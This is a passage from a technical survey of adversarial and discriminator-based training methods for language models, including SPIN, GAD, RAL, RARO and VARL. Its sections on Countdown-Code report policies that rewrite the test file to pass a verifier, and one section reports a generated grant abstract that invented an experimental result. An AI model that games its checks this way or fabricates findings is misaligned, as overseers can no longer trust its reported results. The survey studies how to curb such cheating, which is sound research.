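| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.81 | B |

Suppose A is the correct answer and B is a common mistake that makes up 20% of the reference answers. A policy that answers A 90% of the time then gets a higher reward for answering B, until it gives B as often as the references do. The discriminator rewards answers that the policy gives less often than the references do, whether or not they are correct. The quality of the reference answers therefore limits how good a policy can become when trained with an ideal discriminator. A real discriminator is imperfect, so a policy trained on its scores can end up better or worse than the references.

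### How this differs from supervised fine-tuning

SFT also makes the policy match the reference answers, but the two methods measure the mismatch differently. SFT minimises KL(p ‖ π), which averages over the reference answers. Under the ideal discriminator, the policy's average reward is

Σ π(y|x) log(p(y|x) / π(y|x)) = −KL(π ‖ p)

plus a constant, so each policy update reduces KL(π ‖ p), which averages over the policy's own responses. Both are zero when the policy matches the references exactly. If the policy is too limited for that, they favour different compromises. SFT heavily penalises a policy that almost never gives an answer found among the references. The adversarial reward heavily penalises answers that the references almost never contain.

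*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with adversarial training in a toy example. The reference distribution covered the numbers 0 to 9 and had several peaks, but the policy could form only one. SFT spread the policy's probability across all the peaks and the numbers between them, while adversarial training concentrated it around a part the policy could match well. For a small model imitating a large one, adversarial training may be better, since a few kinds of good answer are more useful than a blend of all of them. But it reduces variety, as it did in the early text generators, and a judge that marks one answer at a time would not detect the loss.

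### SPIN: a policy that serves as its own discriminator

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) removed the separate discriminator. Its method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), starts from a policy already trained with SFT. In each round, the latest policy π_t answers the prompts in the SFT dataset, and a new policy is trained to distinguish those responses from the reference answers.

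The method reuses the formula behind DPO, which expresses a reward in terms of the policy that does best on it. Chen and colleagues use only discriminators whose scores have the form λ log(π/π_t), where λ is the weight of a KL penalty for moving away from π_t. Training one means adjusting π, and the π that makes the best discriminator is also the policy that would score best against it. The loss is

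L_SPIN = −log σ(λ log(π(y_ref|x) / π_t(y_ref|x)) − λ log(π(y_t|x) / π_t(y_t|x)))

where y_t is the response from π_t. This is the DPO loss with the reference answer as the chosen response, the policy's earlier response as the rejected one, and the earlier policy as the reference model. No one compares the two responses, so the reference answer counts as better even when it is worse.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, each round gives

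π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · (p / π_t)^(1/λ)

In the two-response example, λ = 1 takes the policy's probability of A from 0.2 to the target of 0.8 in one round. With λ = 2, it rises more gradually, to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.74 over three rounds. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 0.98, returns to 0.2 in the next round, and keeps alternating between the two. Chen and colleagues proved that, for any λ, a policy that matches the reference distribution stops changing, but whether the policy gets there depends on λ. They note that a larger λ makes training more stable when the policy is close to the reference distribution.

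SPIN started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already been through SFT on UltraChat200k, a dataset of dialogues, and reused 50,000 of the dataset's prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains kept shrinking towards zero. Two more epochs of ordinary SFT added at most about a point. After its second round, SPIN also scored higher than a model trained from the same starting point with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

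One example of what the policy learned comes from a question about how people in Southampton usually commute. The starting model invented exact percentages. The reference answer opened with a disclaimer about having no current data and then named buses. After one round, the model gave a similar disclaimer and described the options without figures.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers limits how well the policy can perform. They call this a human ceiling, but OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat dialogues, so the policy in this experiment was learning to resemble an older commercial chatbot.

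### When SPIN is the same as SFT

Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified version of SPIN is equivalent to SFT. It replaces the logistic loss with a linear one, which is just the score of the policy's response minus that of the reference answer, and samples the rejected responses from the current policy at every step. The reference answers then contribute exactly the SFT gradient. The policy's own responses contribute, on average,

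Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇(Σ π(y|x)) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the derivative of a logarithm, and the last holds because probabilities sum to one. Training lowers the probability of each sampled response, but it samples likely responses more often, and these effects cancel on average. Generating responses therefore uses compute and adds noise without changing the average direction of training.

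This result doesn't fully cover SPIN as Chen and colleagues ran it. They avoided the linear loss because, like DPO without its weighting, it could keep lowering the probability of rejected responses indefinitely. The logistic loss they used instead weights pairs unevenly, as DPO does, and this breaks the cancellation. Sampling from π_t also breaks it once the new policy has moved away from π_t.

At the start of each round, however, the new policy is still equal to π_t and every pair has the same weight, so the average gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by λ/2. Any systematic advantage over SFT has to come from later in the round. The small gains from extra SFT epochs suggest such an advantage exists, although the two methods' training settings may also have contributed.

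### Combining a discriminator with human preferences

A response can resemble the references without being one that people prefer. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) deals with this by training a single scorer on two kinds of pairs:

L = L_BT(reference answer over policy's response) + β₂ · L_BT(human-chosen over human-rejected)

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, and β₂ sets the weight of the human preferences. The scorer and the policy train alternately, each for one epoch while the other stays fixed. The experiments used HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, with 20,000 prompts for the scorer and 66,000 for the policy. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, and the policies were 7-billion-parameter Alpaca models.

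The table gives the share of held-out human comparisons that each scorer predicted correctly:

| Scorer's training pairs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Human preferences only | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 answers against the policy's responses only | 56.6% |
| Both, first round | 66.7% |
| Both, third round | 67.6% |

A scorer trained only to recognise GPT-4's answers was not much better than chance at predicting which response people prefer, and the researchers judged it too poor to train a policy. But adding the same pairs to the human preference data improved accuracy by almost 4 points. GPT-4's answers evidently contain some information about quality, which the scorer could use when it was also trained on human preferences. But its probabilities became less well calibrated, and the average error rose from 0.019 to 0.033 in the first round.

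Policies trained with the combined scorer also did better. One policy trained with DPO won 74.2% of comparisons with its starting model, up from 68.9% when the scorer was trained on human preferences alone.

The researchers concluded that GPT-4's answers are more useful for training the scorer than for SFT, but their results do not settle this. After SFT on GPT-4's answers, the original Alpaca policy scored 1.67 on a separate reward model. Adversarial training with DPO scored 1.92, but ordinary DPO scored 1.84 without GPT-4's answers. With RRHF, another method that trains on ranked responses, the adversarial version scored 1.54, below SFT. A fairer test would have used GPT-4's answers in both methods, for example by running SFT on them before ordinary DPO.

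### Generative adversarial distillation

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Chi and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, uses no human preferences. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, in this case GPT-5-Chat. Customers can see GPT-5-Chat's text but not its token probabilities. When only the text is available, the usual approach is SFT on the stronger model's answers.

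The procedure has these steps:

1. Sample 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and get an answer to each from GPT-5-Chat.
2. Create the discriminator by copying the policy and adding a layer that outputs one score after the last token.
3. Warm up both models for one epoch, the policy with SFT on the answers and the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss.
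4. For each prompt in a batch, sample eight responses from the policy and score them with the discriminator.
5. Update the policy with GRPO, using the scores as rewards and a weak KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.
6. Pair each of the eight responses with GPT-5-Chat's answer, and update the discriminator on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for two epochs.

A full run takes about 2,400 steps. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, this took 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the discriminator keeps changing with the policy. Chi and colleagues found that freezing it led to reward hacking.

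For the evaluation, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and marked both answers out of ten. The score is the policy's share of the combined marks, so 50 means that the two answers were equally good. The table gives results on 500 held-out prompts from the same collection, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 with an average length of 329 tokens:

| Policy | Original score | SFT score | GAD score | Original length | SFT length | GAD length |
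|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat SFT on the same answers for every model, but the differences are small. If GPT-4o gave its own answer 8 out of 10, Qwen2.5-7B's scores of 49.2 with SFT and 50.8 with GAD would mean marks of about 7.7 and 8.3.

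GAD also did better on three test sets from other sources. On one of them, a set of instructions called Dolly, SFT made all three Qwen models slightly worse, while GAD improved them by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Chi and colleagues suggest that SFT memorises wording. The SFT version of Qwen2.5-14B shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD version did, but scored lower. A discriminator that scores whole answers may teach broader features of style that carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

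GAD's answers were also between 13% and 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's on the main test, even though the method rewards resemblance. Chi and colleagues explain that GAD preserves each model's original response length. That roughly fits Qwen2.5-7B on the other test sets, but on the main test its answers grew from 345 tokens to 414. Longer answers may have earned higher scores from GPT-4o, especially since the researchers picked each run's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, subject to a limit on length. Length may also partly explain why the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-5-Chat, a result that perfect imitation could not produce.

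Human evaluation provides some independent support. Annotators compared answers from three of the GAD models with those from the original and SFT versions. In almost all of these comparisons, GAD won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30%, with the rest tied. People can favour longer answers too, so this doesn't rule out an effect of length.

With Qwen2.5-3B, GAD lost most of its advantage over SFT when Chi and colleagues replaced the discriminator's Bradley–Terry loss with the cross-entropy loss of the original image work, which trains the discriminator to classify each answer separately as coming from the policy or the references. GAD's score on the main test dropped from 48.9 to 47.9, compared with 47.5 for SFT. Its average on the other sets dropped from 47.9 to 46.4, compared with 46.2 for SFT.

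In theory, both losses lead to the log ratio of the two distributions. But the cross-entropy loss also fixes the constant c(x), so the discriminator has to learn an absolute level for every prompt, which GRPO then subtracts. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the discriminator only has to learn the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, which may be why Chi and colleagues found it more stable.

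### GAD under other judges

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Meta repeated the comparison with SFT for two of the models. They used the GPT-5-Chat answers that came with GAD and had three other models judge the results. The table averages the scores over the same four sources of test prompts:

| Policy | Judge | SFT | GAD | GAD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 0.5 |
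| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 1.7 |

In the original GPT-4o scores, the same average favoured GAD by 1.65 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The new results confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. GAD was ahead in 22 of the 24 combinations of policy, judge and test set. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B on the Dolly and Vicuna test sets, both with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. All three judges scored the same answers, so the difference between a 0.1-point lead and a 1.9-point lead comes entirely from what the judges reward. That would make sense if much of what GAD adds to SFT is style.

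The smallest leads are weak evidence. Ma and colleagues were promoting a modified version of GAD, which also trains the discriminator on the policy's older responses, so they had less incentive to get the best results from the original. Their main GAD run had 374 warm-up steps and 748 adversarial steps, less than half the original total, and, judging by the step counts, used about half of the available answers. A longer run might have increased GAD's lead, or given it more time to learn habits that only some judges reward.

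## Can a discriminator teach correctness as well as style?

Training rewards a discriminator for finding any difference between the reference answers and the policy's own. The easiest differences to find are often in length, formatting and recurring phrases. If the discriminator relies on these, the policy can earn its reward by matching the style of the reference answers without becoming more accurate.

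In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories, partly by rewarding it when a discriminator judged its stories to be human-written. A discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories kept growing and shrinking in response. Training was steadier when the discriminator instead read another model's short description of each story's plot, style and tone.

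### What remains once the style matches

Optimistically, a discriminator could teach correctness after the policy has learned style. Once the policy's answers match the references in length and format, those features no longer help the discriminator tell them apart, so it has to rely on other differences, which may include mistakes.

The product of 4,271 and 3,968 is 16,947,328. An untrained policy asked for this product might answer with a five-digit number, which a discriminator can reject without doing any arithmetic. Once the policy gets the length right, the discriminator might check the last digit, which has to be 8 because 1 × 8 = 8. The wrong answer 16,847,328 passes both tests, so the discriminator needs a better one to catch it. If the discriminator keeps improving, the policy eventually has to multiply correctly.

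In theory, a discriminator can teach correctness as well as a verifier can. Suppose a question has one correct answer, the references always give it, and the policy gives it with probability a. The ideal discriminator's output, p_data / (p_data + p_gen), is then 1/(1 + a) for the correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so these scores train the policy just as a verifier's scores of 1 and 0 would. Only experiments can show whether a real discriminator comes close to this ideal.

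### Reinforced adversarial learning

Bou and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a method they call reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). Each question comes with a reference answer but no worked solution. The policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The discriminator, a separate language model called the judge, receives the question and the answer but not the reasoning. It outputs a probability without reasoning first, and that probability is the policy's only reward. The judge trains alongside the policy, with some safeguards to keep it from improving much faster than the policy.

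The experiments used three tasks with answers that a program can check, and used the program only for evaluation. In the first, a policy with 0.6 billion parameters multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and write the expression into a Python file. In the third, a policy with 8 billion parameters converted SMILES strings, a way of writing molecules as text, into chemical formulas. For ethanol, for example, the correct conversion is from CCO to C2H6O.

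| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier as reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier multiplied by judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |

The figures are accuracies, except for Countdown-Code, where they are average rewards. In that task, a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2. The larger judge had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks.

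With a large enough judge, RAL matched training on the verifier. Its leads on the first two tasks are within the margin of error, and it trained for longer than the verifier runs because it has to learn its reward during training. On multiplication, it nearly matched the verifier run after 2,000 steps and fully matched it after 3,000. As the policy improved, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, as the theory predicts. When a policy is right 95% of the time, even an ideal judge can correctly classify only 52.5% of an equal mix of reference and policy answers.

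The judge's multiplication prompt described the references as exact products, and its Countdown-Code prompt listed the conditions for a valid solution, so on those tasks the judge did not have to work out the goal from the references alone. The SMILES prompt gave no such description beyond the question itself, which makes that task a cleaner test of whether the judge can infer the goal from references.

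It is also the task where RAL had a clear lead over the verifier. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge gives a useful signal when every response is wrong. If a policy is right 10% of the time, all eight of its responses to a prompt will be wrong 43% of the time. A verifier then gives them all the same score, so GRPO learns nothing. A judge can still score the near misses higher. The judges' scores did rise as errors got smaller, and the effect was stronger for larger judges.

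Credit for near misses can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the verifier's score by the judge's gives every wrong formula zero, and this method still beat the verifier alone by almost 10 points. Correct formulas for one molecule are usually the same text and should get the same score from the judge, which makes the combined reward nearly equivalent to the verifier's alone after GRPO's rescaling. The gap may therefore reflect differences between individual training runs. The reported margins of error are about as large as a test of 800 questions would produce by itself, so they probably don't include variation between runs.

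SFT did better than either kind of reinforcement learning on SMILES, with an accuracy of 0.945. Bou and colleagues suggest that this task may not need much explicit reasoning. They tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off, so the SFT score of 0.005 on multiplication mostly reflects a small model's inability to multiply large numbers without working through the steps. When a model can produce the answer directly, imitating the references may be simpler and work better than training against a discriminator.

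RAL needed a large judge to match a verifier. On Countdown-Code, the policy's performance levelled off or declined with the smaller judges. It came close to the verifier's with a 14-billion-parameter judge and exceeded it only with a 32-billion-parameter judge, almost 19 times the size of the policy. Using such a large judge makes training expensive, although developers can discard it afterwards.

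### What it means to fool an expert

The answers in those tasks were short and left little room for style. Bou and colleagues also applied RAL to scientific writing, where no verifier exists. In the first experiment, the policy was always instructed to write a plausible research abstract, with no subject specified. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. Nearly all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical too, while remaining about as varied as at the start. A frozen judge did not achieve this, even though the judge's prompt named the subject.

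In the second, the policy wrote an abstract for a US National Institutes of Health research grant from the grant's title. The policy was Qwen3-32B, and the judge was a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. Biomedical experts who held or were studying for a PhD then tried to tell which of two abstracts was generated and which was real. Five language models did the same test. A success rate of 50% would mean that the evaluators did no better than guessing.

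| Source of the generated abstracts | Experts fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| Qwen3-32B after SFT | – | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% | 35% |

Training greatly improved the policy's ability to fool language models. The improvement against human experts is less certain, because the untrained policy already fooled them 44% of the time and the trained policy's rate of 55% has a margin of error of 9 points. The language models evidently detected differences that the experts missed.

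Fooling an expert shows that an abstract resembles real ones, but it is little evidence that the proposed research is good. A recognisable style is enough to give a model away, even if its science is sound. Experts found abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 easier to spot than those by the untrained Qwen3-32B, a much less capable model.

The test can even favour false statements. Real grant abstracts often describe preliminary results, so an abstract that includes some looks more authentic. One generated abstract, which fooled all five language models and most of the experts, reported that a new treatment for kidney injury had outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. The policy was given only the title, so this result did not come from an experiment. As a next step, Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge real research results.

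The policy seemed to learn more than vocabulary. In the samples that Bou and colleagues read, later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from the supposed findings and experiments that could rule out other explanations. A reader who judged only the structure of the argument would probably say the abstracts had improved.

### A critic that sees both answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced an earlier method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), which gives the discriminator more information. The discriminator, called the critic, reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side, reasons in writing, then names one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model learns to be both the policy and the critic by reinforcement learning.

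On mathematics, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is less than 55% sure should therefore declare a tie. If the policy reaches the same final answer as the expert, the critic can't tell them apart, so a tie is its best choice and the policy earns 0.6. If the answers differ, the critic has to work out which is right. The policy gets nothing if the critic succeeds, but it can still earn 0.6 or 1 for a wrong answer if the problem is too hard for the critic.

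Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a varied set of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent, for models from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
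| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO improved on SFT in every case but never reached the verifier's accuracy. The gap was smallest on Countdown, where checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic. It was 7 to 10 points on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. RARO's policy and critic were the same model, and therefore the same size. RAL with a judge the same size as its policy also fell short of the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code, so the two sets of results agree more than the headline claims suggest.

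Written reasoning was important for such a small critic. When Cai and colleagues removed it, the critic called every comparison a tie, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as SFT. RAL's judges gave verdicts without written reasoning and may have needed their greater size to compensate.

The critic did learn something about correctness. After training, Cai and colleagues used it to run a knockout tournament between the policy's answers to each problem, with no expert answer for comparison. With 16 answers per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. A critic that recognised only an expert's style would not be expected to favour correct answers.

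RARO also did better than SFT on poetry. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's poem beat a published one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT. Since no verifier exists for poems, this result depends on how reliably GPT-5 judges them.

### When the discriminator learns only style

Damani and colleagues found much less evidence that a discriminator can teach correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty Python programs, each paired with a human-written repair. Human repairs tend to change only a few words or symbols. A policy rewarded only by a discriminator also learned to make small edits, but its programs were no more likely to pass their tests. The researchers reason that the size of an edit is visible in the examples, whereas correctness is only implied.

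The same thing happened on Countdown-Code, one of the tasks on which RAL succeeded. A discriminator alone did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 3 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Discriminator size | Same as the policy | Up to 32 billion |
| What the discriminator read | Both complete files | The expression, and whether the policy had changed the test file |
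| Training | One pass through 15,000 prompts, about 120 steps | 4,000 steps to pass the verifier |
| References that cheated by changing the test file | 10% | None |

Size cannot be the only reason, because RAL with a judge as small as the policy still reached a reward of 0.718, well above SFT's 0.449. Training length is a likely factor, since 120 steps may be too few if a discriminator has to exhaust the surface cues before it gets to arithmetic. The shorter input probably helped too, because it removed most of the surface cues from the start.

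### Using a verifier for correctness and a discriminator for style

Damani and colleagues' main proposal divides the work. Verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL) gives the policy the reward

R = V(y) · D(y)

where V(y) is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D(y) is the discriminator's probability that the response came from the references. A wrong answer earns nothing, however natural it looks. Among correct answers, the ones that most resemble the references earn the most. The discriminator trains only on responses that pass, so it doesn't spend effort on telling wrong answers from right ones.

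On program repair, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those people make. Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions in its prompt not to, which would make its repairs much harder for a programmer to review.

For stories, VARL replaced the verifier with a language model that compared each story with a human-written one. According to a second, stronger judge, VARL raised the trained model's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training without the discriminator scored slightly higher but produced less varied stories. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

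VARL also helped when the verifier was faulty. In Countdown-Code, the policy returns the test file along with its solution, so it can pass by rewriting the test. Models trained on the verifier after SFT rewrote the test more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, the rate was about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

Multiplying the two scores was important here. Suppose the discriminator gives an honest expression 0.5 and a rewritten test 0.02:

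| Response | Verifier | Discriminator | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rewritten test | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Adding the scores gives cheating twice the reward of an honest failure, so a policy that can't yet solve the puzzles will learn to cheat. Multiplying them gives cheating almost no reward. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, adding worked much worse than multiplying on Countdown-Code, but about as well on program repair, where the policy couldn't cheat this way.

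The protection against cheating comes from the references, but 10% of them also cheated. An ideal discriminator would reward cheating whenever the policy cheated less often than the references, so it would not push the policy's rate down to 1%. The real discriminator did, perhaps because it kept training on the policy's older responses, which included a burst of cheating early in the run. If most of the references had cheated, the discriminator might well have encouraged the policy to cheat too.

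### Discriminators as a supplement

Other methods use a discriminator only to supplement a reward or loss that already works. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) keeps its discriminator fixed throughout training, so it doesn't really compete with the policy. The discriminator is adapted from POLAR, a reward model that estimates whether two responses came from the same source. It compares each of the policy's responses with a stored answer from a 235-billion-parameter model. The result becomes an extra term in the SFT or GRPO loss, while a verifier checks whether the response followed the instructions in the prompt.

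The conversion from POLAR's output to the extra term is odd. With p as the similarity between the two responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the published formula is

1 − 8(p − 0.5)²

This is highest at p = 0.5 and equally low at 0 and 1. A response that POLAR scores as almost certain to match the stored answer therefore gets the same penalty as one it scores as almost certain not to match.

Qian and colleagues report gains over GRPO of 5.8 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over two instruction-following tests. However, those gains include the effect of an added SFT stage. Compared with ordinary SFT followed by ordinary GRPO, the gains were 2.5 and 0.9 points.

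They also checked whether the discriminator was simply teaching the policy to write answers of the right length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they replaced POLAR's score with two scores based only on length. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, these gave 88.2% and 89.7%, compared with 88.5% for POLAR, so length alone worked about as well on the skill that the training targeted. POLAR did better than both on general knowledge and programming, so it may add something there.

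Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, instead used discriminators to keep the policy close to the reference model. The usual KL penalty compares token probabilities, which can be a poor guide to meaning. "Hi there" is one letter away from "Hit there" but means much the same as "Good morning to you". Their method, GANPO, compares the two models' internal representations. It runs both models on the same chosen and rejected responses and trains discriminators to identify which model each representation came from. When the discriminators succeed, GANPO adds a penalty to the policy's ordinary DPO or SimPO loss.

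GANPO raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval by between 0.7 and 2.2 points across two models and two losses. The benefit was clearest when the models sampled their words more randomly, because instruction following deteriorated less with GANPO than with DPO alone.

Jiang and colleagues rely on the preference loss, rather than the penalty, to teach correctness. The discriminators also learn to distinguish one model's representations of chosen responses from the other's representations of rejected ones. This gives them some information about quality, but only what the preference labels contain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model scored 48.7% with the penalty and 48.4% without it.

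## Why is training against a moving discriminator unstable, and what steadies it?

A discriminator learns its scores from one version of the policy, and the scores start to go out of date as soon as the policy changes. A policy that keeps following old scores can go past the point where it matches the reference answers. An updated discriminator then pushes the policy back, possibly too far. This oscillation can happen even if each new discriminator is perfect.

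### A cycle with perfect discriminators

A simplified calculation shows how. It uses the earlier example with two responses, in which the reference answers are A 80% of the time and the policy starts by giving A only 20% of the time. In each round the discriminator reaches its ideal score, log(p/π), where p is the references' probability for a response and π is the policy's. The policy then maximises this score, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from its current version. The solution to the RLHF objective gives

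π_new ∝ π · (p/π)^(1/β)

The log-odds of A, log(π(A)/π(B)), are 1.39 for the references and −1.39 for the starting policy. Each round adds 1/β times the remaining difference to the policy's log-odds, so

new error = (1 − 1/β) × old error

where the error is the policy's log-odds minus the references'. The table shows the policy's probability of giving A, which should be 0.8:

| β | Error multiplied by | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
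|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.985 | 0.20 | 0.985 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.996 | 0.008 | 0.99998 |

With β = 1, the policy reaches the target in one update, because the difference between the two scores equals the change it needs. With a smaller β, the policy overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. These swings die out if β is between 0.5 and 1, repeat forever at 0.5, and grow below 0.5. SPIN's update has the same form, so it alternated in the same way with λ = 0.5.

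### What real training adds

In practice, policies don't fully maximise the score in each round. With GAD's KL weight β of only 0.001, a policy that did would change sharply from one round to the next. But GAD takes one small policy step between discriminator updates, which steadies training much as a large β would.

Real discriminators also move in small steps, which can cause overshooting by itself. Suppose β = 2, which gave a smooth approach in the table. The discriminator starts with ideal scores, but after each policy update it closes only 10% of the gap between its current scores and the new ideal. The policy's probability of A is then 0.50, 0.79 and 0.92 after the first three rounds, and it peaks at 0.995 in the eighth before falling. The overshoot happens because the discriminator still scores A higher long after the policy has begun to produce A too often. These swings eventually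 die out.

GRPO removes another source of stability. In the calculation, the two scores get closer together as the policy nears the target, so the policy's steps shrink. GRPO prevents this by dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If a group contains only A's and B's, a score difference of 0.01 produces the same update as a difference of 2.77, so the policy keeps taking large steps until the discriminator's preference reverses. Cai and colleagues left this division out of RARO, though their reason was that it biases training.

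When many responses are possible, a policy can also return to earlier mistakes. A discriminator that trains only on the latest responses may stop recognising a mistake that the policy no longer makes, and that mistake can then earn a high reward again.

### Averaging over past opponents

The policy and the discriminator play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Cycles are common in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the move that beats the latest one goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The only strategy that nobody can exploit is to choose each move with probability one third.

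Fictitious play, a method from 1951, instead chooses the best response to the average of all past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it plays paper until paper makes up more than two thirds of the past moves, then switches to scissors. It keeps switching, in longer and longer runs, but each move's share of the total approaches one third. A trick that beats only the latest opponent no longer helps if it loses to the earlier ones.

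Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that only the average strategy is guaranteed to converge, while the latest strategy may keep cycling. This is a problem for language models because deploying the average would mean storing many old policies and sampling from them, which takes a lot of memory.

### Nash learning and circular preferences

Munos and colleagues studied a different game, in which two policies compete for people's approval. This game matters most when preferences are circular. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls score-based models' inability to represent such cycles a decisive disadvantage.

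Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person prefers one response to another. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

In the paper's main example, 30% of people prefer response 2 to response 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. Overall, 2 beats 1 in 65% of comparisons, 1 beats 3 in 67.5%, and 3 beats 2 in 67.5%. A reward model fitted equally to all three pairs scores response 1 slightly higher than the others. Without a KL penalty, RLHF then always produces response 1, although people would choose response 2 over it 65% of the time. The Nash policy produces responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%.

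Munos and colleagues argue that this mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. It is also less sensitive to the make-up of the population, whereas a small change in that make-up can switch RLHF from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2. However, the Nash policy picks at random regardless of which group a user belongs to, so many people still get a response they like less.

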